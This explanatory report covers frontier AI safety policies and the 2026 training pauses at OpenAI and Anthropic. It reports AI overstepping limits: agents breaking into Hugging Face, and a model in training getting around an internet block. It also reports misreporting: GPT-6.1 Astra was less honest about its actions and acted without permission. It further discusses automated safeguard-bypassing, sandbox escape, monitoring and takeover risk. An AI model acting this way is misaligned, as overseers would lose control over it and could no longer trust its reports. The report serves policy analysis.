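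The clearest success was on the goal that already had human results for comparison. Anthropic had been paying outsiders who found ways around its safeguards. It tested its automated system on eight of the questions it had given them, using three generations of its filters for biological weapons. Anthropic reports that the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of question and filter, and took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the outsiders. Anthropic judged the results itself, but someone else could repeat the test.

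Nobody has a comparable test of whether training gives a model the intended character. Anthropic published its alignment assessments, but it tested its own arguments on deliberately misaligned models less than it had intended. It also stopped routinely reviewing samples of its training data because the reviews found nothing that existing checks had missed. The data may have been fine, or the reviews and the existing checks may miss the same problems. Anthropic has retired the goal while it considers which goals would most help alignment.

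The deadlines may also be too late. Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. But the broad security goal isn't due until July, which could be months too late if the early estimate is right.

### What version 3.0 gave up

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) reported that under version 3.0 the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

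GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists what the company still promises to do whatever its rivals do. Anthropic will keep at least ASL-3, its third level of protection, for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. If a model could carry out high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic will describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. If a model can automate research, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in the roadmap, so the action this capability threshold triggers is tied to dates that the company can change.

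Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked, fix what hadn't and make its decisions more transparent. The argument for making a pause conditional on a lead is that if one careful company stops while others are close behind, less careful developers will build the most advanced AI. Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Two weeks before the change, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

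In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company later said it had defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered detailed warning tests. Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, a change it described as minor.

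In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit. This doesn't answer the critics, who objected that the policy no longer obliges it to pause.

### Planning without knowing when

Under an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises that if a model gains a certain ability, a certain safeguard will be in place. The developer doesn't have to predict when a model will gain that ability. The three early company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards were inadequate.

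The developer still has to know how fast the ability is approaching. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 100 on some test, the laboratory runs the test every three months, and the safeguard takes four months to build. Up to seven months may then pass between a model reaching the trigger score and the safeguard being ready. The trigger can therefore be no higher than 65 if scores rise by 5 points a month, and no higher than 30 if they rise by 10.

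Anthropic's first policy required such a margin, a sixfold buffer in scale. A year later the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A capability is *High* if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and *Critical* if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability, and while it is still developing a model with a Critical one.

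In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra that involved tools, which required extra computing power estimated at 20 percent of the amount monitored. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, as Axios reported in "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools". Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

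The threshold seems to have influenced OpenAI, which applied the stricter rules to an unreleased model without waiting to be sure. But an if-then commitment works best when the developer has built the safeguards before the model gains the ability, and OpenAI did not have the required safeguards ready. Many Astra workloads had to wait while engineers moved them to more secure systems. The Hugging Face attack also came before the designation, so the threshold gave no warning of it.

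### The AI 2040 roadmap

The draft AI 2040 alignment roadmap ties a company's whole strategy to capability. Its authors, who call the draft a set of research notes, assume that a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and is willing to pay a high price for safety. They divide the plan into four phases:

- *Preparation* lasts until AI speeds up the labour of AI research about threefold.
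- *Mitigation and elicitation* covers the period when models may be scheming but can also do a great deal of useful safety research. The company tries to limit the danger and get as much of that research as possible.
- The *pause* begins when models have enough general ability to automate both AI research and continuing safety work. The company stops making them more capable and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.
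- *After the handoff*, AI systems develop their own successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions.

The authors prefer to pause late because more capable models can do more of the safety research, although the risk grows in the meantime. A company with a large lead could pause earlier.

The company pauses when its models reach a capability threshold, but it also needs evidence of alignment before it hands over control, and it has limited time to get it. If it leads by six months and must keep one month in reserve, it has five months to make its models trustworthy, however hard that turns out to be. If it fails, it can hand over control anyway, let a rival overtake it or look for another option. The authors think that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows their plan, because such a small lead adds so little safety. They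 also expect real companies to pass the thresholds without pausing.

### How a safety case produces research tasks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The method comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it as one way for AI developers to justify developing or releasing a system.

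Suppose a laboratory can continue training a coding agent only if it shows that the agent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging outside systems during the run. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step that would have to go wrong | Evidence so far | Chance the laboratory has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent tries to reach outside systems | Earlier versions tried in at most 5 percent of similar runs | 5% |
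| It gets out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it works in | Hired attackers got out in 10 percent of attempts | 10% |
| Staff fail to stop it in time | No tests on agents that hide their intentions | 100% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200, which is five times too high. The laboratory's research task is now to show that its monitors and staff stop at least 80 percent of escaped agents in time, or to strengthen the sandbox until only 2 percent of escape attempts succeed.

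The laboratory can divide the last step further. In August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and then gave staff up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm in serious cases. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. If the August limits still applied, nearly all of the delay would come before the order. Stopping workloads faster would then barely shorten the delay, and researchers would do better to find out what an agent could do in an hour.

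Like ARIA's proofs, this argument covers only the dangers somebody thought to include. Multiplying the chances understates the risk if the steps tend to fail together, and evidence from one model may not apply to a more capable one.

### OpenAI's proposal and the stops of 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". The company doubts that such cases can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

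Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the managers in charge of training would be accountable for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of finished models. The reviewers would also all be employees of the company doing the training.

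By 18 November OpenAI had put part of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

OpenAI made the proposal after a summer of interruptions that were not on any published schedule. The table lists the main stops at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026.

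| When | What stopped | What prompted it | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | Staff access to a long-running OpenAI model | New kinds of failure that existing tests had missed | Limited access returned after new tests and monitoring |
| July–August | Some OpenAI research that used tools, two weeks of reinforcement learning and the largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra | Work resumed in stages, with stronger isolation and monitoring |
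| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training got around a block on internet access | The pause lasted 11 days |
| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI dropped this version |
| November | Initial training of Anthropic's next model | A decision to meet a higher safety standard | Anthropic moved the start to January, or later if safety progress falls short |

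OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first of these stops. The company's existing tests had not covered the failures, so a plan based on those tests could not have predicted the pause. A developer can still prepare to stop without knowing why it will need to, by building a stop switch, deciding who may use it, and having safety work ready for the people and computers that a pause leaves idle. OpenAI did much of this only after the summer's incidents.

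OpenAI's decision to pull GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of evidence stopping a plan. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, pushed ahead without permission, and sometimes used outside services when that might be unsafe. A capability threshold would probably have missed these problems, because they concern the model's behavior rather than its capabilities and fall outside the three areas in OpenAI's framework. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, because it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month before and could reuse the same base model.

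### Do the triggers bind?

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends rules that companies expect to rewrite. He concedes that if-then commitments are often vague and poorly justified, but argues that rigorous risk management for AI could take decades to develop and that companies can meanwhile try rough rules, notice problems and improve them. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their rules and whether they eventually settle the questions those rules leave open.

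Anthropic does well at revising its safety policy often. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is the ninth version in less than three years. But the number of revisions doesn't show whether the rules got stronger. In 2024, Anthropic broke its rule on testing intervals by finishing a round of tests three days late, then relaxed the rule by extending the interval from three months to six. The company argued that rushing made the tests worse, which may be true.

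OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly lets the company's leaders reject the recommendations of its safety advisers, although a board committee oversees their decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August the company was looking to change the framework, just as Astra approached the framework's highest level. The changes could make the framework stricter, but OpenAI would be writing them when the existing rules were about to constrain it.

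A small change in how Anthropic defines its capability threshold for AI research could decide whether the company has crossed it. The threshold refers to AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. That autumn METR examined Anthropic's internal data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The estimate uses a different starting point from the threshold and covers only some tasks, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed it.

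The stops of 2026 are evidence that companies will sometimes give up time for safety. OpenAI accepted significant costs and delays, and Anthropic postponed training by at least six weeks without citing any incident. The stops are weaker evidence that written triggers work, because this record contains no clear case where a company wanted to continue and its own rule prevented it. OpenAI would probably have stopped some training after the Hugging Face attack even without a framework, and Anthropic's delay was voluntary.

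Both companies now want triggers that apply to everyone. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay Jakub Pachocki published eight days earlier.

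OpenAI would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 7 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. In the earlier Chinchilla example, the loss fell from 1.94 to 1.81, so perplexity fell from about 7.0 to 6.1. A common measure would make it harder for a company to redefine its own threshold. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki himself says the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values, and the company has not proposed how anyone would enforce the limits.

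Dario Amodei went further on enforcement the same day. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he wants a law that would let regulators block training as well as release and give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. For now, Anthropic itself will decide in January whether its safety work has progressed far enough to start training.
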